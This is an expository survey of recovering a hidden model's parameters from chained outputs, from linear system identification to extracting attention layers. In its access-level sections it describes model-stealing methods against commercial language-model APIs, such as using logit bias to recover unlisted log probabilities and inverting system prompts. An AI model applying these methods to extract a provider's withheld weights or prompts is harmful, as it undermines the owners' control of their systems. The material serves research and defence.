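# Recovering a Hidden Model's Parameters from Chained Outputs and Known Inputs

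## The question, and what counts as recovery

Parameter recovery means working out the numbers inside a system from a record of its inputs and outputs. Engineers who model aircraft or chemical plants call it system identification. Computer-security researchers, whose target is usually a machine-learning model that belongs to someone else, call it model extraction or model stealing. In one version of the problem, each output becomes part of the next input. A population model that computes next year's population from this year's has this form, and so does a chatbot, which writes its answer one word fragment at a time, computing each from all the text before it.

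The problem is of commercial interest because of chatbots. Companies sell access to their chatbot models through an API (application programming interface), which takes in text from a customer's program and sends back the model's answer, while the model itself stays on the company's servers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of the model's architecture or size. A paying customer can still collect many inputs and outputs, and may be able to use them to work out some of what the company withholds.

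### A model that runs on its own output

The hidden model f has parameters θ, the fixed numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The observer, who is trying to recover θ, knows the general form of f and the starting input x(0). The model computes x(1) = f(x(0); θ), then x(2) = f(x(1); θ), and so on. These are chained outputs, and a trajectory is one run from one starting input. In many systems, further inputs arrive from outside during the run, such as a pilot's commands or a user's second message, and the observer knows those too.

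The rule x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b has two parameters, few enough to solve for by hand. Suppose the observer sees the values 2, 5, 11. The step from 2 to 5 gives 5 = 2a + b, and the step from 5 to 11 gives 11 = 5a + b. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 6 = 3a, so a = 2 and b = 1. Later values (the next is 23) only confirm the answer. The calculation depends on the assumed form of the rule. The rule x(t+1) = x(t)² − 5x(t) + 11 also turns 2 into 5 and 5 into 11, but its next value is 77. An observer who had not ruled it out would need that next value to tell the two rules apart.

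If the same model starts at −1, its output equals its input, since 2·(−1) + 1 = −1. The trajectory therefore stays at −1, which is called a fixed point. Every step gives the same equation, −1 = −a + b, which holds whenever b = a − 1. A model with a = 5 and b = 4 would produce the same trajectory from −1, but from a start at 0 it would give 4 where the true model gives 1.

In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) treat this situation in general for linear systems that change continuously in time. They define the set of all parameter settings that would have produced the observed trajectory, and call the parameters identifiable from that experiment if and only if the set has one member. Further experiments can only remove members. In the example above, the constant run leaves every point on the line b = a − 1, and adding a single step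 from a new start, 2 to 5, leaves only a = 2, b = 1. A fitting program that had only the constant run would still return some a and b. Ulusarslan and colleagues warn that such programs often give no indication that other values fit equally well.

Identifiable therefore means fixed uniquely by the observations, given unlimited data of the permitted kind and unlimited computing power.

### Identifiability, data and computing time

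Recovering the parameters raises three separate questions: whether the observations determine them at all, how many observations are needed, and whether the calculation is feasible in practice. People often conflate these questions, even though a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

In *Local identifiability of networks with nonlinear node dynamics*, Vanelli and Hendrickx ask whether perfect knowledge of a network's input-output behavior would uniquely determine its weights. If it would not, the weights are not identifiable, and even unlimited high-quality measurements cannot guarantee their recovery.

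Even when parameters are identifiable, recovering them can take an impractical amount of data. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs two-layer networks of width 3k that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of their inputs. If each input number can take p values, that fraction is at most 1 in p^k, and an observer needs on the order of p^k queries to find an input with a nonzero output. With k = 10 and p = 256, the number of brightness levels in an ordinary image pixel, this is about 10²⁴ queries for a network thirty neurons wide. Chained outputs can also stop providing new information. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a run starting at 4 goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and approaches the fixed point 2. After twenty steps it is within two millionths of 2, so an observer who sees only four decimal places learns nothing new from later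 values.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. If a model's only output is the product of two secret primes, that output determines both primes, because factorization into primes is unique. But for primes of a thousand bits each, no known method can find them in practical time on existing computers. Neural networks raise similar difficulties. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. No method can therefore be efficient in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

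*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a favorable answer to all of these questions at once for a single attention head, the component of a language model that mixes information from different positions in the text. For a simplified head that works on vectors of length d, the parameters are unique once two matrices are merged into one, except in a degenerate case. Recovering them takes a number of queries proportional to d², and the running time grows only as a fixed power of d.

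### Exact weights, effective parameters and functional copies

The raw weights of most neural networks are not identifiable, because different weights can define the same function. For example, the network y = 3σ(x) + 5σ(2x + 1) has two neurons, where σ is a fixed nonlinear activation function. The first neuron has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3; the second has 2, 1 and 5. Swapping the two sets of numbers changes the list of parameters, but the formula becomes 5σ(2x + 1) + 3σ(x), which is the same sum in a different order and gives the same output for every input.

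A change of parameters that leaves every output unchanged is a symmetry, and no observation can detect it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for reordering the neurons of a hidden layer. A layer of ten distinct neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same outputs. Rescaling is another symmetry when σ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and bias while halving its outgoing weight has no effect on the output, because 3σ(x) equals 1.5σ(2x) for every x.

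The observer can still recover some combinations of the weights. For a single ReLU neuron v·σ(w·x) with w positive, the observer can find the product v·w, but not v and w separately. Such combinations are effective parameters, which are what remains of the raw weights after one removes the symmetries. Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2020), in *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations*, give a simpler example, in which a quantity x grows at the rate (a + b)·x. Only the sum a + b is identifiable, so replacing it with a single parameter c makes the model fully identifiable. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many more symmetries, including those of attention layers, where two weight matrices affect the output only through their product.

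The trade-off between a and b at the fixed point is weaker than a symmetry such as exchanging two neurons, which preserves the output on every input. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for parameter changes that preserve the output only on particular data. A new starting input reveals wrong values of a and b.

Jagielski and colleagues reject recovering the exact weights as a goal, since it is impossible for ReLU networks, among others, and rank three weaker goals. The most demanding is a copy that agrees with the target on every possible input. The next is a copy that agrees with the target on most inputs from a chosen source, including those the target gets wrong. The loosest is a copy that does the task as well as the target, whether or not it makes the same mistakes. A functional copy is a model that behaves like the target, whatever its own weights are. Any claim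 to have made one needs to specify which inputs it covers and how close the match is.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's has about 100,000. The body of the network turns the text so far into an internal vector h, a list of numbers whose length is the hidden dimension (4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models). The last layer multiplies h by the output matrix W. The result, z = W·h, contains one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA model, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2 percent of all the weights.

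A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, which many services let the user set. With three tokens, logits 2, 1 and 0, and T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor, so even a complete list of probabilities determines the logits only up to a shared constant. APIs that report probabilities usually give them as log probabilities, which for the most likely token at T = 1 is −0.41.

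The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual refinement, which is to keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities before drawing. If only the most likely token is kept, the choice is deterministic, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text as input.

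In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the text itself passes from one step to the next. Implementations also store intermediate results in a key-value cache, but only to save time. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache from six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything at each step. Under greedy decoding, the models produced exactly the same tokens as before. An observer who has the whole text therefore has the whole state. This is a large advantage over an engineer watching a physical system, because the observer can also start the chain at any point by submitting text the model never wrote and asking for the next token.

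The advantage shrinks when part of the text stays hidden. Operators often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies observers who try to discover such a prompt. Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these reasoning tokens take up room in the model's context and customers pay for them, but the API offers at most a summary of them. The visible answer then depends on a long stretch of chained output that the observer never sees.

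Recurrent networks, an older design, carry a hidden state even when all the text is visible. This state is a vector that the network updates at each step and uses to compute its output. In the simplest case, the state obeys s(t+1) = c·s(t) and the observer sees only y(t) = k·s(t). The ratio of two successive outputs gives c. But k and s(0) affect the outputs only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged. An observer who knows the starting state can separate them, and theorems often assume that it is known. For example, Vanelli and Hendrickx, who study networks with unmeasured nodes, assume that every node starts at zero before known signals drive the network.

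### Levels of access

Results on parameter recovery differ greatly in what they let the observer send and see. The levels below run from most access to least.

| Access level | Observer sends | Observer receives | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact vectors | Any numerical vectors | The exact numerical output | Theorems, laboratory networks |
| Full logits | Any text | The logit of every token in the vocabulary | Theorems, open models on the observer's own machine |
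| Top few log probabilities | Any text | Generated tokens, plus log probabilities of the likeliest candidates at each step, often up to 20 | Some commercial APIs |
| One log probability | Any text | Generated tokens, each with its own log probability | Some commercial APIs |
| Text only | Any text | Generated tokens | Other commercial APIs, chat websites |

At the top level, each question is a value query: the observer chooses any input and gets the model's exact numerical output. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume this access. Customers of a language model don't have it because they can submit only tokens, and Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason earlier attacks on small networks do not carry over to language models. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no production model that returned full logits. Commercial services fall in the lower three levels, and Liu and colleagues list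 some that return the top 20 probabilities and others that return none.

Full logits completely determine the next-token distribution for a given text, but a short list of the top tokens leaves out some of the probability. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much is left out for a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6 percent of the probability on average, and the list doesn't show how that probability is divided among them. An observer who sees only text has to estimate even the large probabilities by requesting the same continuation many times and counting the results, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes. Ten thousand draws are enough to estimate a probability of 0.67 to within about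 half a percentage point, but a token with a probability of one in a million will most likely not appear in them at all.

Other settings can move a service up the table. Some APIs have offered a logit bias, which lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An observer can search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely, then use it to compute that token's log probability, even though the API never lists it.

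The table ranks access by how much each answer reveals about the model's probabilities, but access that reveals more does not always make it easier to build a functional copy. Nie and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on school mathematics, raising its score on test problems from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then used it as a teacher to pass the skill on to a student, a copy of the model from before this training. A student that learned from the teacher's full logits on mathematics prompts closed 99 percent of the measured gap between its probabilities and the teacher's, but acquired only 56 percent of the teacher's gain in accuracy. A student that learned from the teacher's written solutions, which are chained outputs in plain text, acquired 96 percent of that gain.

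## Theorems on linear systems that feed on their own output

The state of a linear system is a list of n numbers. The system computes each new state by multiplying the current one by a fixed square table of numbers called a matrix. Language models are not linear, but linear systems are much easier to analyze, and small examples show how chained outputs can hide parameters that other experiments would reveal. Most theorems about linear systems assume that the observer reads numerical vectors, either exactly or with small random errors, which is more information than commercial APIs provide.

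### When the observer sees the whole state

Suppose x(t+1) = A·x(t), where A has rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), and the observer sees every coordinate of x(t). At each step, the new first coordinate is 0.9 times the old first plus 0.2 times the old second, and the second coordinate halves.

A run from (0, 1) continues with (0.2, 0.5) and (0.28, 0.25). Multiplying A by (0, 1) gives its second column, so that column is (0.2, 0.5). In the next step, 0.2 times the first column plus 0.5 times the second equals (0.28, 0.25). Subtracting half the second column leaves (0.18, 0), and dividing by 0.2 gives the first column, (0.9, 0), so the three states determine all four parameters.

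A run from (1, 0) goes to (0.9, 0), (0.81, 0) and so on. The second coordinate stays at zero, so the second column of A never affects the run. Any matrix whose first column is (0.9, 0) would produce the same states.

For the general rule, let X be the matrix whose columns are the states x(0), …, x(n−1), and let X⁺ be the matrix whose columns are their successors x(1), …, x(n). Then X⁺ = A·X, so A = X⁺·X⁻¹ if X has an inverse. The inverse exists exactly when the columns of X span the whole space, meaning that every vector is a linear combination of them. If they don't, a longer run without noise doesn't help, because once one state is a linear combination of the earlier ones, so are all the states after it.

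Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory*, restate a theorem of Stanhope and colleagues that expresses this geometrically for continuous time. One trajectory identifies A if and only if it does not lie in a proper invariant subspace, which is a smaller space that A maps into itself. In the example, these subspaces are the origin, the line through the origin and (1, 0), and the line through the origin and (1, −2). A multiplies vectors on the first line by 0.9 and vectors on the second by 0.5. These factors are A's eigenvalues, and the nonzero vectors that A only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors.

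A randomly chosen start has zero probability of landing exactly on one of these lines, but a start near one still makes A hard to recover. From (1, 0.001), the first step gives (0.9002, 0.0005), so the second column of A affects only the fourth decimal place. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) proves that the closer the start lies to an invariant subspace, the longer two different matrices can produce nearly the same trajectory. Qiu and colleagues found that almost every random system is identifiable in the strict sense, yet their score for how well a random start separates competing matrices tends to zero as the dimension grows.

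For some matrices, no single start is enough to recover A. If A is the identity matrix, every run just repeats its starting vector, so in n dimensions the observer needs n runs from n independent starts. *Invariant functions and metrics in complex analysis* (2011) states that a single good start exists if and only if each eigenvalue of A has only one independent eigenvector. The identity is the extreme case, with n independent eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 1.

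The contrast between the two matrices is an instance of a general law, which Boullé, Halikias and colleagues (2026) prove in *A zero-one law for one-shot system identification*. The law covers models in which unknown coefficients multiply known terms, which may be any analytic functions of the state. For a given true system, either no input determines the coefficients, or almost every input drawn from a nondegenerate Gaussian distribution does. The input may be a starting state, and the law also holds for sets of several inputs. After a run, the observer can check success by testing whether the evaluated terms are linearly independent. Boullé and colleagues recovered the equations of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, from one trajectory in this way. Their theorem assumes noiseless data and doesn't cover models that are nonlinear in their parameters. For those, *One-shot identification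 of analytic systems* (Boullé, Halikias and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2N + 1 generic experiments suffice to separate all distinguishable settings of N parameters.

Known inputs can move parts of the state that some starting states would leave at rest. With inputs, the rule is x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where u(t) is the input and the matrix B determines how it enters. Ulusarslan and colleagues define the visible subspace as everything that the starting state and the inputs can reach through repeated application of A. They prove that a sufficiently varied input determines B completely and A on the visible subspace. If that subspace has dimension k, the remaining n(n−k) parameters of A are free. In their tests on random sparse systems, whose matrices contain many zeros, all combinations of system and starting state were identifiable when the starting state had no zeros, but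 only 27 percent were when each of its entries had a 75 percent chance of being set to zero.

### When part of the state is hidden

Usually the observer sees an output and not the state itself:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), y(t) = C·x(t).

Let A be as before, and suppose the input enters the second coordinate, so B = (0, 1), and the observer sees only the first, so C = (1, 0). If we measure the hidden second coordinate in units half as large, its values double. B then becomes (0, 2), and the entry 0.2 in A, which carries the second coordinate into the first, becomes 0.1, but the outputs don't change.

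A change of basis describes the same hidden state in different coordinates. For any invertible matrix S, the system (S⁻¹AS, S⁻¹B, CS) gives the same outputs as (A, B, C) for every input, provided the starting state changes coordinates too. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) therefore define the goal as recovering one member of this family. The example has eight parameters, four in A and two each in B and C. The matrix S has four free entries, so four effective parameters remain.

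Two conditions ensure that a change of basis is the only ambiguity. Controllability means that inputs can move the state in every direction, or equivalently that the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B span the whole space. Observability means that every part of the state eventually affects the outputs, which holds when the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ span the space. If C were (0, 1) in the example, the observer would see only the second coordinate, which halves at every step regardless of the first, so the eigenvalue 0.9 would not affect the outputs. A system that satisfies both conditions is minimal, meaning that no system with a smaller state has the same input-output behavior.

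The Ho-Kalman procedure computes a set of matrices from a system's response to a single pulse. With the system at rest, the observer sends an input of 1 followed by zeros. The outputs are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which are called the Markov parameters. In the example, the first five are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.302 and 0.2968. The response to any other input is a sum of shifted and rescaled copies of this sequence.

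1. Arrange the Markov parameters in a Hankel matrix H, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Each column stands for a past, a pulse that arrived some number of steps ago, and each row for a future, an output some number of steps ahead.
2. Find the rank of H, the number of its independent columns. The past can influence the future only through the n numbers in the state, so the rank of a large enough H equals n for a minimal system.
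3. Split H into a product O·R, where O has n columns and R has n rows. In the true system's coordinates, O would consist of the rows C, CA, … and R of the columns B, AB, ….
4. Take C from the top of O and B from the left of R.
5. Build a second matrix H⁺ from the Markov parameters one step later. It equals O·A·R, which the observer solves for A.

In the example, H has the rows (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.28). Enlarging it to three rows and columns does not raise its rank, because the third column is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. The state therefore has two coordinates. The simplest way to split the two-by-two H is to let O be the identity and R be H, which gives C = (1, 0) and B = (0, 0.2). H⁺ has the rows (0.2, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.302), and A = H⁺·H⁻¹ has the rows (0, 1) and (−0.45, 1.4). These matrices differ from the originals but produce the same output for every input sequence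 when the system starts from rest. In the new coordinates, the state consists of the current output and the output that would follow if no input arrived.

Small errors in the Markov parameters usually give H full rank, so the observer has to decide which directions are real and which come from noise. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The observer keeps the n strongest directions. Tsiamis and colleagues explain that the guarantees for this step require the errors to be smaller than the smallest nonzero singular value of the noise-free H. That value is about 0.10 in the example but can be very small in larger systems. The same table of pasts and futures exists for a language model, with logits as its entries.

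### When the output becomes the next input

Chaining corresponds to u(t) = y(t). Substituting C·x(t) for the input gives

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·C·x(t) = (A + BC)·x(t).

The run depends on A and B only through the sum A + BC. For example, if c = 1, a one-dimensional system with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 and another with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 both have a + bc = 0.8. Starting from 10, both produce 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on.

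No change of basis connects these two systems, because in one dimension a change of basis rescales b and c but leaves a unchanged. The systems also behave differently once someone breaks the chain. With the state at 10 and an input of zero, the next state is 5 in the system with a = 0.5 and 2 in the other. An ordinary input-output experiment would therefore reveal information that a chain doesn't. Starting the chain from a different state doesn't help, since the sum is the same from every start. With larger matrices, adding any matrix D of the right shape to B and subtracting D·C from A leaves the chain unchanged. The theorem of Ulusarslan and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires the state and the input to vary independently, and in a noiseless chain the state determines the input exactly.

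Engineers know this problem from closed-loop identification, the study of systems that run under feedback, often because switching the controller off would be unsafe. Ivar Gustavsson, Lennart Ljung and Torsten Söderström analyzed it in a 1977 paper on identifying processes in closed loop, and Ljung's textbook *System Identification: Theory for the User* covers it at length. One classical remedy is to switch between feedback rules. If the observer can also run the system with u(t) = −y(t), the state shrinks by a factor of a − b instead of a + b. For the system with a = 0.5, these factors are 0.2 and 0.8, and half their sum is a.

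Another remedy is a known outside input r(t) on top of the fed-back output, so that u(t) = y(t) + r(t). The state then follows

x(t+1) = (A + BC)·x(t) + B·r(t).

Here B also appears on its own. In the one-dimensional example, adding r = 1 at a state of 10 makes the next state 8.3 if b = 0.3 and 8.6 if b = 0.6. In general, the observer applies the Ho-Kalman procedure to the response to r, which gives A + BC, B and C in some basis. Subtracting BC from A + BC then gives A in the same basis. This kind of feedback preserves controllability and observability, so a minimal system remains recoverable.

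The outside input has to vary enough. A common requirement is persistent excitation of a given order, meaning that no fixed linear relation holds among that many consecutive input values. A constant input has order 1, since each value equals the one before. For controllable systems, a persistently exciting input of high enough order guarantees recovery from one experiment. This follows from the fundamental lemma. *Beyond the fundamental lemma* (2024) lists extensions to uncontrollable systems and to several kinds of nonlinear ones.

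Randomness can do the work of an outside input, even if the observer doesn't choose it. Let the output be y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is fresh noise at each step, and let this noisy output return as the next input. The state then obeys x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·y(t). Substituting this rule into itself repeatedly expresses the output in terms of earlier outputs:

y(t) = CB·y(t−1) + CAB·y(t−2) + CA²B·y(t−3) + … + e(t).

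The weights on the past outputs are the Markov parameters of the unchained system. They are 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, … for the system with a = 0.5, and 0.6, 0.12, 0.024, … for the one with a = 0.2. Without noise, y(t−1) is always 0.8 times y(t−2), so both sets of weights predict the same next value. Noise breaks this fixed ratio. An observer with enough data can then estimate the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared prediction error. The Ho-Kalman procedure recovers A, B and C from these weights, up to a change of basis.

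The argument assumes that the system is minimal and that A is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Stability makes the weights on the distant past shrink toward zero. Without it, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the parameters. For example, the system with a = 2 and b = −1.2 has the same a + b = 0.8 as the system with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If the noise is Gaussian, both chains have been running for a long time, and the second system's noise is twice as large, their outputs have exactly the same statistics. An observer who doesn't know the size of the noise cannot tell the two systems apart.

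To separate A from B, the noise must also enter the fed-back input. If the noise disturbs only the state and the fed-back output is still exactly C·x(t), the run again depends on A and B only through A + BC. Tsiamis and colleagues account for this by adding a random term to the fed-back input when they extend one-trajectory results to systems under feedback. In this respect, a language model resembles the noisy chain when it samples its tokens and the noiseless chain when it uses greedy decoding.

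### How much noisy data is enough

When outputs are noisy, recovery is never exact, so the useful theorems bound the error after a finite number of observations. The simplest setting is again a visible state, which now follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is random noise. Least squares estimates A as the matrix that best predicts each state from the one before. For a stable system observed for T steps, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires about a hundred times as much data.

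For one-dimensional systems, Tsiamis and colleagues quote Mann and Wald's classical result that the standard deviation of the error approaches √((1 − a²)/T) in long runs. With T = 100, this is about 0.087 for a = 0.5 but only 0.014 for a = 0.99. Slowly fading systems are easier to learn because each disturbance stays in the state for longer and shows up in more observations. Systems at or beyond the edge of stability are easier still. The error falls at least as fast as about 1/T if all eigenvalues have size exactly 1, and exponentially if the state grows without limit and the eigenvalues meet a mild condition.

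Successive states of a single run can be nearly as informative as independent observations, although each state resembles the last. In a simulation by Tsiamis and colleagues with 25-dimensional states, the error from one trajectory stayed close to the error from independent samples, even when the largest eigenvalue was 0.99. They also report lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do much better than least squares in the worst case.

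When the state is hidden, the observer first estimates the weights on past inputs and outputs by least squares, then applies Ho-Kalman. The error in the weights still shrinks at about 1/√T, provided the number of past steps in the fit grows slowly with the length of the run. For the noisy chain, this result requires that A be stable and that the eigenvalues of A + BC be at most 1 in size. The Ho-Kalman step is more sensitive to error because of the weak singular values. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) bounds the error when the observer has one run of inputs and outputs. *A New Approach to Learning Linear Dynamical Systems* (Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first algorithm that learns the parameters from one run with data and computing time that both grow only polynomially, assuming the system is observable, controllable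 and does not grow exponentially.

An observer who can restart the system may prefer many short runs to one long run, which may be unsafe if the system is unstable. *Learning the Dynamics of Autonomous Linear Systems From Multiple Trajectories* (Xin, Chiu and Sundaram, 2022) studies an observer who sees only noisy outputs and controls no inputs. Its method uses N short runs to recover A and C up to a change of basis, with an error of about 1/√N. This also holds for unstable systems if the starting states average zero.

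Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, compare ways of dividing a fixed amount of data. They consider m runs of length T with n-dimensional states, and measure squared prediction error on a new run of the same length. Once m is at least comparable to n, the worst-case error is proportional to n/(mT), as if all mT observations were independent. With fewer runs, it is at least of order n²/(m²T). For n = 100 and 10,000 observations in total, ignoring constant factors, a hundred runs of a hundred steps give an error of 0.01, and ten runs of a thousand steps give at least 0.1. Part of this gap arises because the thousand-step case is also tested on a longer run, but Tu and colleagues show that a few long runs also do worse than independent data tested over the same length. A chatbot customer can easily start a new run by opening a new conversation.

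These favorable rates depend on noise or inputs reaching every part of the state. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, construct systems where this fails, even though every parameter is identifiable. In their main example, the states form a chain in which each state receives a fraction ρ of its own last value and the same fraction of its neighbor's, with ρ below one half. Noise enters only at the two ends. A sustained change in one state changes the next by ρ/(1 − ρ) as much, or one third when ρ = 0.25. After ten links, less than 1/50,000 of the change remains, so the observer has to estimate a coupling at the far end of the chain from a signal that has almost vanished.

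Tsiamis and Pappas prove that for a class containing such systems, every algorithm needs at least

N ≥ (4ⁿ⁻³ / 3ε²) · log(1/δ)

observations in the worst case to reach error ε with failure probability δ, for suitable values of both. Ten more dimensions multiply this bound by about a million. Larger inputs can compensate, but their energy would have to grow exponentially as well. The critical quantity is the controllability index, the number of steps a disturbance needs to reach every part of the state. If the index stays small as the system grows, and the system stays far enough from being uncontrollable, a polynomial amount of data is enough. In simulations with a related chain, data requirements appeared to grow exponentially when inputs drove only the last state, or the last and a middle one. Driving every second state brought them down to polynomial growth.

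### What the outputs can fix when the full parameters are out of reach

Some properties of A are easier to recover than A itself. The third column of the enlarged Hankel matrix was 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, and each value of the pulse response is likewise 1.4 times the previous value minus 0.45 times the one before that. These numbers appear in the characteristic polynomial of A, λ² − 1.4λ + 0.45, whose roots are the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. The rule holds because every matrix satisfies its own characteristic polynomial (the Cayley-Hamilton theorem), so A² = 1.4·A − 0.45·I, where I is the identity. Multiplying by C on the left and by any state on the right turns this into a rule for the outputs. The rule doesn't depend on B, C, the starting state or the choice of basis.

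The observer can therefore find the polynomial without finding good coordinates, a step that often amplifies errors. Suppose the entry 0.2 in A is really 2,000, and the second coordinate is correspondingly small, starting at 0.0001. An observer who sees both coordinates to three decimal places reads the first as 0, 0.200, 0.280, 0.302 and the second as 0.000 throughout. The observer can't recover the entry 2,000, because an entry of 1,000 with a start of 0.0002 would give the same readings. But the observer can still use the first coordinate to compute 0.280/0.200 = 1.4 and (0.302 − 1.4·0.280)/0.200 = −0.45, which determine both eigenvalues.

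Hsu, Hardt and Hardt (2020), in *Linear Dynamics*, prove the general statement for systems with hidden states, noise and inputs. Each output follows a rule that combines past outputs, past inputs and noise, and the weights on the past outputs give the characteristic polynomial. They estimate these weights with iterated least squares, because ordinary least squares is biased when the noise at successive steps is correlated. Their error also shrinks as 1/√T. The system must be observable, because an eigenvalue that never affects the output cannot appear in the rule.

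Small errors in the polynomial's coefficients can cause large errors in the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are distinct, their errors are proportional to the coefficient errors, by a factor that grows as the eigenvalues get closer. When two coincide, as in λ² = 0, changing the constant term by 0.0001 can move them by 0.01. With n equal eigenvalues, a coefficient error ε can cause an eigenvalue error of order ε^(1/n).

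In a chained system, this method finds the polynomial of A + BC. For the one-dimensional examples with noisy feedback, the outputs obey

y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + e(t) − a·e(t−1).

The observer sees the past output, which has coefficient 0.8, but not the past noise, which has coefficient a. Hsu and colleagues describe models with such noise terms as significantly harder to estimate than models with only past outputs. In a chain, the sum a + b is therefore easier to learn than a or b separately.

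## Theorems on learning an attention layer from text it generates

An observer who sees only a language model's text has sampled tokens instead of numerical vectors. Theorems about this case start with *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, February 2024), which studies whether an observer can learn a single attention layer from prompts and the tokens the layer samples in reply. However, this layer is far simpler than a commercial model.

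### Attention as a reweighted Markov chain

Each token i has an embedding e(i), a vector of length d. If the last token of the text is i, the attention layer gives each position that holds token j the score e(j)ᵀ·W·e(i), where the matrix W contains the layer's parameters. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In the model that Ildiz and colleagues study, the probability that the next token is j equals the total weight on the positions that hold j.

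Two positions with the same token have the same score, so a token that appears twice gets twice the weight. This makes the layer equivalent to a modified Markov chain. In an ordinary Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Let P(i, j) be the probability that token j follows token i when every token in the vocabulary appears equally often in the text, and let s(j) be the share of the actual text that consists of token j. Then

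Pr(next token is j) = s(j)·P(i, j) / Σ s(k)·P(i, k),

where i is the last token and the sum runs over all tokens k. The layer follows a fixed table P, but at each step it reweights the table's entries by how often each token has appeared. The whole text therefore influences every draw.

Suppose there are three tokens, and the base probabilities after token 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the prompt 1, 2, 1, the tokens have shares 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Multiplying gives 0.333, 0.1 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives next-token probabilities of about 0.77, 0.23 and 0. An observer who submits this prompt many times can estimate the first two probabilities and divide each by its token's known share to recover the ratio P(1, 1)/P(1, 2) = 5/3. Token 3 never appears, so the observer learns nothing about its base probability. Base probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 would give the same next-token probabilities.

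A second prompt, 3, 1, gives the missing ratio. The next token is 1 with probability 0.71 and 3 with probability 0.29, so P(1, 1)/P(1, 3) = 5/2. Since the three base probabilities sum to 1, the two ratios determine them: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The equivalence depends on strong assumptions. The embeddings must be linearly independent, so their length d must be at least the vocabulary size K. The output layer must be tied to the embeddings so that each token's embedding gives a score of 1 to that token and 0 to all others. The value matrix, which in an ordinary attention head transforms each embedding before the head averages them, must be the identity. The main theorems also leave out information about word order.

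Under these assumptions, each table P without zeros corresponds to exactly one W, ignoring the part of W that never affects the output. For example, adding a constant to every score for a given last token doesn't change the softmax output. This leaves K(K − 1) effective parameters, or six in the three-token example. The observer can estimate P without knowing the embeddings, but needs them to convert P into W.

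### Which prompts are enough

Ildiz and colleagues give an exact condition for recovering W, using one graph for each of the K tokens in the vocabulary. The nodes of token k's graph are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and an edge connects two of them if at least one prompt ending in k contains both. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed tokens most probable. With unlimited samples, it recovers W exactly if and only if all K graphs are connected.

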